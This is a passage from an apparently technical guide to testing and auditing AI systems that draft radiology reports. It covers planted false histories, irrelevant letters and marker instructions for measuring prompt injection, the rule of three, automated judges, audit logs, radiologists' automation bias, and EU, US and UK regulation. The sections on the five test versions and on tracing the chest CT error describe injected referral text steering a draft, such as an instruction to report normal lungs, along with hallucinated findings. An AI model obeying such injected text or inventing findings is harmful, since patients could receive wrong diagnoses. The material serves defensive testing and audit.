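| There is an 8 mm nodule in the left upper lobe, unchanged since the previous CT. | Wrong side | 0.94 | 1 |
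| There is a 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe, growing since the previous CT. | False history | 0.75 | 1 |
| There is an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since the CT of 12 March. | Invented date | 0.88 | 0 |
| The lungs are clear. | Omission | 0.10 | 1 |

Word overlap scores the correct draft lower than three of the faulty ones. RadMatch's count is much better, but it is the same for the wrong side, the false history and the omission, because it counts errors per finding. Its detailed record would distinguish them. RadMatch would probably miss the invented date, since none of the ten attributes covers the date of an earlier scan.

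If a clinic's referral letter contains a false patient history, checking drafts only against the letter would pass a draft that repeats the false history and fail a correct one. A hospital therefore needs to compare each draft with both its sources and an independent reading of the images.

A total score is also a poor measure of particular kinds of error. On the CT test set, RadMatch's count of all errors had a τ of 0.63 with the number of invented findings that radiologists counted, but only 0.08 with missed findings and 0.03 with wrong locations. The last two figures are uncertain because few cases contained such errors. Even so, a hospital worried about missed findings should count them separately.

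### Five versions of each case

A hospital can test how referral text affects its drafts by running the same examination through the system several times and changing only the text. Lee and colleagues used this design in MC-CXR to measure how often context turned a right answer into a wrong one. The hospital can also change the side of the body named in the text and claims about change over time, neither of which MC-CXR changed, and ask for full drafts instead of single answers.

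| Version | What the system receives with the images | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The real referral, after a check against the record | The reference | Ordinary performance |
| None | No referral text | Original | The contribution of the history |
| False | The original with one fact changed | Original | Copying of false history |
| Irrelevant | A letter about another problem, such as the patient's knee | None | Distraction by unrelated text |
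| Marker | The original plus a harmless instruction | Original | Obedience to outside text |

The hospital has to check the original referrals first, because many real requests contain errors. The clinic's letter for the chest CT, for example, is itself false. The testers could remove its instruction to make the false version, then write a corrected letter to replace the original.

The false letter should keep the length and style of the original, so that the planted fact is the only difference. Changing one fact per case, such as the side, size or trend, shows which errors the system copies. When the trend is changed, the hospital could supply the earlier scan in half the cases, because the system cannot reject a false claim of growth without it.

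Testers should compare the false version with the original, not with the version with no referral. Even accurate context changed some correct answers in MC-CXR, and a model can confuse left and right even when the letter is correct or absent. Suppose testers plant a wrong side in 200 letters, and it appears in 30 drafts with the false letter and 4 with the original. The false letter then accounts for a net 26 of the 200 cases, or 13%.

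The marker instruction is a command to add something harmless that the system would never write by itself, such as an unusual word at the end of the draft. Using a different word for each case makes a chance match very unlikely, and testers can find the word with a simple search instead of judging whether the system followed the instruction. They should place the instruction in letters, scanned attachments and earlier reports, because the hospital's software may process each differently.

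If the marker appears, outside text can control part of the draft. The system may still follow other instructions even if the marker doesn't appear. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, the redesigned system stopped every attempt to replace the report but few attempts to change a diagnosis through a text field. The testers should also compare the findings in the marker version with those in the original, since an instruction can alter a draft without producing the marker.

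The tests should run on a copy of the complete system, including its filters and text recognition. This copy should not be able to write to patient records, because a false letter or a marker could otherwise end up in a real patient's history.

### Results to report separately

The five versions produce several kinds of result, and a single average would hide the differences between them:

- obedience = drafts that contain the marker ÷ drafts made with the marker instruction
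- copied errors = planted errors that the draft states as fact ÷ planted errors
- unsupported statements = statements without a source ÷ all statements in the drafts
- omissions = reference findings missing from the drafts ÷ all reference findings
- clinical severity = the share of each kind of failure that could have harmed the patient

Testers should separately count drafts that attribute a planted claim to the referrer and include the conflicting image findings, because these drafts haven't copied the error. Grading severity separately follows the same reasoning as MPIB's clinical harm event rate, which excludes attacks that succeed without causing serious harm.

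A system can do well on some of these measures by doing badly on others. A system that ignores referrals would never follow instructions in a referral letter or copy from it, but its drafts would be no better with the original referral than with none. A system that writes almost nothing would make few unsupported statements but many omissions.

Two simple controls help reveal such systems, and the first is an empty report. Schwartz and colleagues found that an empty report scored higher than drafts by MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model, in 1.0% to 90.7% of studies, depending on the measure. If an empty report often scores higher than a draft on a hospital's chosen measure, the hospital should choose another.

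The second control is a standard normal report that is the same for every patient. Corbière and colleagues compared such a report with those generated by 13 CT models on four sets of scans. In 38 of the 41 combinations of model and scan set tested, the model made significantly more serious errors than the standard report did. The models correctly reported some abnormalities but added even more that the reference didn't support. In one set, a model called Merlin reported a previous hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist had described a prostate.

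A normal report is useless to a patient with cancer, so a drafting system that outperforms one has met only a low standard. The comparison is still fair because radiologists often start from a normal template and edit it.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

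(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A system that has no failures in 300 independent test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. In a department that drafts 100,000 reports a year, that would be about 1,000 faulty drafts annually.

If a drafting system makes no errors of a given kind in *n* test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of that error is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, for drug side effects that a trial didn't observe. The limit is about 1% for 300 cases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 cases would be about 1.5%.

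The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 50 of the 300 cases are chest CTs, finding no failures among them is still consistent with a chest CT failure rate as high as about 6%.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If testers notice only half the omissions and find none in 300 drafts, the upper limit on the true omission rate is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.5), or about 2%.

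The cases must also be independent. Sixty patients with five versions each produce 300 drafts, but no single measure has 300 independent cases. The obedience rate, for example, uses only the 60 marker versions, so even with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital needs 300 patients and 1,500 drafts.

Even 300 clean marker results apply only to letters like the ones tested. An attacker can choose the wording that works best, and 300 variations on a polite request for an unusual word don't represent what a determined attacker would try. The rule of three is more useful for copied errors and unsupported statements, which arise in ordinary work.

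### Repeated runs

A system can write different drafts from the same input. Suppose it obeys an instruction injected into a particular referral letter 10% of the time. The chance of seeing this failure at least once is 10% with one run and 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five. The hospital should therefore run at least some cases several times and report both the average failure rate per draft and the share of cases with at least one failure.

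Repeated runs also show how much the drafts vary when the letter stays the same. If two runs with the original letter differ in their findings 8% of the time, an 8% difference between the original and irrelevant versions is little evidence that the letter affected the findings. Running 30 cases ten times gives a precise answer about those 30 cases, but increasing the sample size requires new patients.

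The scoring software's results can also vary between runs. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch four times on the same reports with its random settings switched off. The error count stayed the same for more than 99% of the chest X-ray reports but only 76% of the CT reports, although the averages barely changed.

Changing the language model inside RadMatch had a larger effect. On the CT reports, RadMatch counted 2.18 errors per report with Gemma 4 31B and 2.91 with GPT-4.1. A hospital that changes this model between two tests could mistake the difference for a change in the drafting system, so it should keep the same model and record its version.

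### Cases the model has already seen

A model may do better on a test if its training data included the same reports. Many developers train on public collections such as MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied cases for several of the test sets above. In Corbière and colleagues' comparison, the training data for the HoloCT models included 315 of the 399 scans in one test set, which left 84 for a fair test. On those 84, both HoloCT models made more significant errors than the standard normal report.

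A hospital's own recent cases are safer to test on, provided that it never sent them to the supplier. If the supplier adapted the model to the hospital's archive, the test should use only examinations done after the adaptation and exclude patients whose earlier reports were in the training data. Otherwise the model may reproduce a patient's history from its training data, so removing the referral might not remove the history.

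The reference reports can contain the same errors as the drafts they are used to judge. A radiologist who edited the system's draft may have kept some of its wording and errors, and one who read a false referral may have repeated it. The test should therefore use reports written without the system, and a second radiologist should check the images before reading the referral. Labels for public data also need a radiologist's review. When Lee and colleagues built MC-CXR, their radiologist overruled the automatic label in 26 of 240 cases.

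### Automated judges and human readers

Testing 300 cases in five versions produces 1,500 drafts, more than most departments can ask radiologists to read closely. RadMatch can score them without the reports leaving the hospital. It takes about 50 seconds per CT report on two consumer graphics cards, or roughly 21 hours for all 1,500. Running many comparisons at once cuts this to under two hours.

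The testers should give the judge the same checked indication for all five versions, not the altered letters. RadMatch can use the indication to decide how serious an error is, so a false letter could change the scoring as well as the draft. An instruction in the letter could also influence the judge.

Developers often validate a judge by showing that it agrees with radiologists about as well as they agree with each other. That can be a low standard, because when radiologists disagree a lot, a judge can match their level of agreement and still be wrong about many drafts. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, the Stanford study of patient summaries, reports agreement of 0.55 to 0.56 between GPT-5 and the radiologists and 0.53 between the two radiologists, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Schwartz and colleagues' study, the two radiologists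 had a τ of only 0.39 when they compared omissions in two reports on the same image.

The hospital can correct for some of the judge's errors if radiologists read a random sample of the drafts. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all drafts, and the sample shows that it catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The estimated true rate is then

(0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 14%

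This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which drafts are faulty. It also depends on the radiologists' readings being correct, so at least two radiologists should read each sampled draft and settle their disagreements.

*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) lists requirements for a reader study that could support clinical claims, including at least two radiologists who don't know which system wrote each report, reports shown in random order, and rules set in advance for settling disagreements. The readers should rate missed findings, unsupported findings and findings on the wrong side of the body separately. In the paper's own study, the researchers couldn't confirm which files their reviewers had seen, so a hospital should store every draft with the versions of the system and referral letter that produced it.

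Measuring agreement between readers is difficult when failures are rare. If two readers each flag three of 100 drafts but never the same one, they agree on 94 drafts and on none of the failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example κ is slightly below zero, which fairly reflects the readers' agreement. But κ can be unstable when nearly all the drafts fall into one category, and it is undefined if both readers give every draft the same label, as happened in one of the safety assessments in *TransXplainRRG* (2026). The hospital should therefore also report how many drafts each reader flagged and how many both flagged.

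Some results can be checked without a judge. A text search finds the marker, and a simple program can find most planted sizes and dates. Radiologists then have more time to decide whether the images support a statement and whether an error would have harmed the patient.

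## Auditing a drafting system in clinical use

Testing before clinical use covers only the model, prompts and referral letters that a hospital had at the time. Later, the supplier may replace the model, clinics send letters unlike the test cases, and radiologists edit drafts under time pressure. To learn how often errors reach patients, the hospital has to audit reports from routine work, which it can do only if it recorded how the system produced each draft.

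### What to record for each draft

An auditor needs seven records to reconstruct a draft.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Referral as received | The letter, attachments and earlier reports in their original form, with sender and time |
| Text as the model received it | The complete input after text recognition and filtering, including characters that don't show on screen |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt, template and filters, and the settings that control randomness |
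| Data fields and images used | Each value with its provenance, and a list of the images supplied |
| Draft | The text before anyone edited it |
| Edits | Each change, with its author and time |
| Signed report | The final text and any later corrections |

The hospital has to keep both the referral letter and the text the drafting model received, because the two can differ. If text recognition misreads "12 mm" in a scanned letter as "72 mm", a draft that gives 72 mm looks like a hallucination to an auditor who has only the letter. If the system uses several models, the hospital also has to keep each model's output, since an error may have started with the model that reads the letter.

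*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a system that Duke University Health System built to answer clinicians' questions about a single patient's record. Scout links each claim in its answers to a source. In 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. Its log connects each task to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. A security review before the wide release found that the logs had to be independently verifiable, so the team began sending prompts and responses to the health system's central log index. A hospital whose supplier keeps the only log of a drafting system has the same weakness, because it cannot check the supplier's account of what happened.

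Even these logs had gaps. The team excluded 1,706 of 82,171 records, mostly because they were duplicates or had fields that seemed misaligned, and a second export had 101 fewer users. Such gaps hardly affect a count of users, but a single missing record can make it impossible to investigate a patient's report.

The log also preserves any injected text, so if an auditor uses a language model to search the log, the instruction in the clinic's letter reaches that model too.

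### Tracing an error in the chest CT

Suppose the hospital learns months later that its report on the chest CT was wrong. The auditor first compares the draft with the signed report. If the error is only in the signed report, it arose during editing. If it is already in the draft, the auditor searches the model's stored input for a source of the error and reruns the system on that input.

| Error in the draft | What the input contains | Rerun | Cause if the rerun confirms it |
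|---|---|---|---|
| "The lungs are normal" | An instruction to report normal lungs, and images that show the nodule | Without the instruction | Prompt injection, if the nodule appears |
| "Growing 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe" | The same claim in the letter | With "left" changed to "right" in the letter | Misleading context, if the side in the draft changes too |
| "Compared with the CT of 12 March" | No date for an earlier scan | Several times, unchanged | Hallucination; the date may differ between runs |

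The missing nodule is the hardest error to explain because models also overlook lesions without being instructed to, so one rerun is not enough. If the nodule is missing from 18 of 20 drafts with the instruction and 3 of 20 without it, the instruction accounts for about (18 − 3) ÷ 18, or 83%, of the omissions with it. The instruction therefore probably caused the original error, though the reruns don't prove it.

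For the invented date, no rerun is strictly necessary if the log holds the whole input and no date appears in it.

This procedure is for explaining errors that someone has already found. Finding them requires other methods, each of which misses some errors.

### Comparing drafts with signed reports

Software can compare every draft with its signed report with almost no effort, but the comparison shows only what the radiologist changed. An error the radiologist overlooked and a sentence they checked and accepted both appear as unchanged text.

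- corrected drafts = drafts with an error × share of errors caught
- wrong reports = drafts with an error × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and radiologists catch 80% of them, they correct 8% of drafts and sign 2% with the error still there. If they come to trust the system and catch only 40%, they correct 4% and sign 6%. The number of signed reports with a serious error would triple, but the hospital would see half as many corrections, which looks like an improvement.

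Acceptance seems to rise with experience. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 study in which five radiologists worked with a research model's drafts for 756 chest X-rays. During the study, the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The researchers attribute this to growing confidence, which they say didn't necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. An audit based on edits could not show whether radiologists were changing fewer drafts because their confidence was justified or because they were checking less carefully.

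The clearest evidence that a draft can receive fewer edits yet contain more errors comes from outside radiology. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays to a common standard, making over 20% fewer edits to the model's summaries than to physicians' summaries. Senior physicians then rated the edited model summaries about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented or garbled content. Most of these errors were minor, and many concerned the order of events.

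An audit should include drafts that nobody changed, especially those that a radiologist signed within seconds, as well as heavily edited ones. In ordinary work, auditing heavily edited drafts mainly finds errors that a radiologist has already fixed. A small sample of the most heavily edited drafts would have been enough in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, where all 11 reports with unsupported content were among the 30% with the lowest similarity scores. But the residents in that study were looking for errors, and their corrections presumably lowered the scores.

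### Second readings

A second radiologist who interprets the images from scratch can find errors in reports that the first radiologist signed. This is the most informative audit method but also the most expensive, so a hospital can use it only on a sample of reports.

One second reader will not find everything. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the same reports. Of the 369 errors and omissions they marked in machine-written reports, 295 (80%) were marked by only one of the three, and the share was even higher for the original reports. If all these errors were real and each reader had the same independent chance *p* of finding one, the share that exactly one reader finds would be

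3*p*(1 − *p*)² ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)³]

which equals 80% when *p* is about 0.19. Each reader would then be finding only a fifth of the errors. Much of the disagreement was probably about what counts as an error, so the true chance is likely to be higher.

Radiologists do better when they know that a text may contain planted errors. In a study by Corbière and colleagues, four radiologists checked altered CT reports, with two reading each report. They recorded an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven, or roughly 70% to 80% of the number planted. This was a dedicated search without the pressure of a normal working day.

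The sample should also include reports written without drafts, and the second reader should not know which are which. Without this comparison, the rejection rate for drafted reports could look alarming. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers rejected machine-written reports in 29.5% of 8,580 ratings, but also rejected 26.7% of the radiologists' own reports.

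### Automated error checking

Software can check the wording of every signed report and finds many errors that human reviewers miss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, studied 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital where senior radiologists had already reviewed the work of junior ones. Two experts still found errors in the text of 4.6% of them. The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct.

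The team also gave three radiologists 300 of the faulty reports. The radiologists found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for the model. A radiologist who noticed an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit, so these figures understate how many errors the radiologists noticed.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, found a much smaller difference. They used real errors that radiologists at another Chinese hospital had made and later corrected. On 100 faulty and 100 correct reports, DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of the errors, junior radiologists 80% and senior radiologists 78%. The model's false alarm rate was 3%. The comparison may have favoured DeepSeek-R1 because it had helped find candidate errors for the answer key, although a senior radiologist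 made the final decisions.

DeepSeek-R1 caught 28 of 29 location errors but only 10 of 19 additions, the category closest to hallucination. The junior radiologists caught 84% of the additions on average. On the larger test set, the model caught 81% of additions, but this was still its lowest rate for any type of error.

Neither study covers errors that only the images can reveal. Wang and colleagues defined errors as problems visible in the text, and Zhou and colleagues excluded reports that needed a second look at the images. If the chest CT report describes a growing 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe in both the findings and the impression, the text is consistent and passes the check, whatever the images show. A report that calls the lungs normal throughout would also pass.

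False alarms are also more common for the kinds of error that a false history causes. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 50 detections of each error type in real reports. Both confirmed 84% of the transcription errors, but only 60% of the left-right errors and 30% of the errors about change since an earlier scan.

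A hospital should be careful about using a model's flags to compare its radiologists. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a model flagged potential problems in 14.1% of 638 reports, with rates for individual radiologists from 4.8% to 27.5%. These differences may reflect writing style or the mix of cases as well as accuracy.

### Incident reports and retesting

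Incident reports can reveal errors that no text check would find, for example when a surgeon opens the scan and sees that the radiology report put the nodule in the wrong lung. But they include only errors that someone noticed and reported, and might never include an invented scan date, for example. The number of incident reports is therefore a poor measure of the error rate.

As use grew at Duke, Yeh and colleagues couldn't sort problems quickly enough through informal channels, so they replaced them with a reporting form inside Scout. They still could not compile a complete series of incidents.

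The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model, prompt, template or filter changes, using stored inputs from the log as well as the original test cases. In May 2026, for example, Scout's developers found that a component could fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout might then have answered without evidence, because the software had already made its only check. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that now run before every release.

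Such tests show only that known failures have not returned. Clinicians found another defect in Scout when they evaluated a discharge summary task. The model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors record medication could spot the error. The team changed the task so that the model copies medication details word for word, and later extended this rule to all users.

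Duke also requires more evidence as more people use a saved task. For up to about five users, the task must succeed more than 85% of the time on at least five patients. For up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Tests this small can miss rare errors. By the calculation used for tests before deployment, a task that succeeds in all five cases could still fail 45% of the time, and one that succeeds in all 30 could still fail almost 10% of the time. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them. Only two of the 752 saved tasks had completed approval for use across the health system.

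### How well radiologists catch errors in drafts

Every drafting system relies on the radiologist to correct the draft, and review removes many errors but not all of them. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* summarises studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which software alone had false positive rates of 5.8% to 27.6%, while radiologists who used it had rates of 2.4% to 12.6%.

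Few experiments have planted errors in a draft report and counted how many remained in the final version. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) came close in a pilot with three radiologists and 20 chest CTs. Half of the simulated drafts contained one to three planted errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant increase in clinically significant errors. But the pilot included only about 15 readings of faulty drafts, so it could have missed a substantial increase.

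In an audit of emergency discharge notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited this draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented statement. It was presumably easier for them to notice than an invented scan date would be for a radiologist, because a splint is a prominent part of a patient's treatment.

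Wrong software suggestions can strongly affect what readers see on mammograms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 with false negative software suggestions and 14 with false positive ones. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less often and for shorter periods. A draft that reports normal lungs could affect the search for the nodule in the same way.

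*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
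| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These numbers don't transfer directly to drafting, because the suggestions were single categories rather than paragraphs, and the researchers made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *Augmentation or erosion* raised the concern that fluent text could be more persuasive than a category, but found no study that tested this directly.

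Readers also appear to be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either software or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from software. Overall accuracy was still lower with software (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms. Clearly labelling machine-written text may therefore help, as readers could put too much trust in a draft that looks like a trainee's work.

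### Faster reading

Drafts save radiologists time, but some of the saving may come from less checking. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for a chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with drafts, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm that an X-ray is normal, but not to compare the draft with a referral letter and an earlier report. Drafts also saved the most time when they reported no abnormalities, so radiologists may check least for omissions.

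Drafts can make reading faster without making it less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds while sensitivity for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from drafts wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who did not. Neither result rules out the possibility that drafts improve the average report but introduce a few serious errors that radiologists would not have made alone.

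There is little evidence from routine use. The live study at Northwestern compared 11,980 X-rays reported with drafts to the same number reported without them, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*, but its reviewers checked the accuracy of only a sample. For commercial impression drafting, *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, found that raters considered potential harm very low, whether a person or a model had written the impression. The raters judged finished texts without time pressure, and the study did not measure how radiologists edit drafts. The paper acknowledges that such ratings may miss rare but serious failures. At 100,000 reports a day, serious errors that survive review in one report in 1,000 would affect 100 patients daily.

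One remedy is to have the radiologist interpret the images before seeing the draft. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for an unaided first reading, with a written record of the reader's impression. With that record in the audit log, the department could check whether the draft changed the radiologist's mind. The unaided reading would take up much of the time that drafting saves, so a department might require it only for a random share of examinations. The department can also plant errors in drafts for old examinations, outside the live system, and measure how many its radiologists catch. From that figure and the rate of corrections, it can estimate how many errors reach signed reports.

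### Who is responsible

The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for its content, even if a model wrote the draft. The supplier and the hospital also have duties, which depend largely on whether the system is legally a medical device.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment. An independent body must assess most such software before sale, and the manufacturer must then monitor it and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act classes AI in these devices as high-risk and requires suppliers to build in automatic event logs and a means of human oversight. Hospitals must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system's operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

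Six months is too short a retention period for the chest CT. If a follow-up scan reveals the error a year later, the hospital may already have deleted the records that could explain it.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The medical device rules already apply.

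US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. A system that drafts from images is therefore a device. One that only turns dictated findings into an impression may be exempt if the radiologist can independently review the basis for its output. When a device may have caused a death or serious injury, the hospital has to report it to the manufacturer, and it also has to report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration.

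In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software with a medical purpose, and manufacturers report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 also makes the organisation that installs health software responsible for assessing and recording its hazards.

In a 2024 joint statement, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommended that departments monitor the stability and safety of AI tools over the long term, as well as checking them before purchase.

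*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* assigns hospital IT security staff to verify where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, and a clinical governance committee to oversee tests of its clinical performance. The three failures in the chest CT would also need different people. Security staff would investigate the instruction in the letter, the department would ask the clinic about the false history, and the supplier would have to explain the invented date. Before that, the radiologist has to correct the signed report and tell the clinic, because the patient's treatment may already depend on it.
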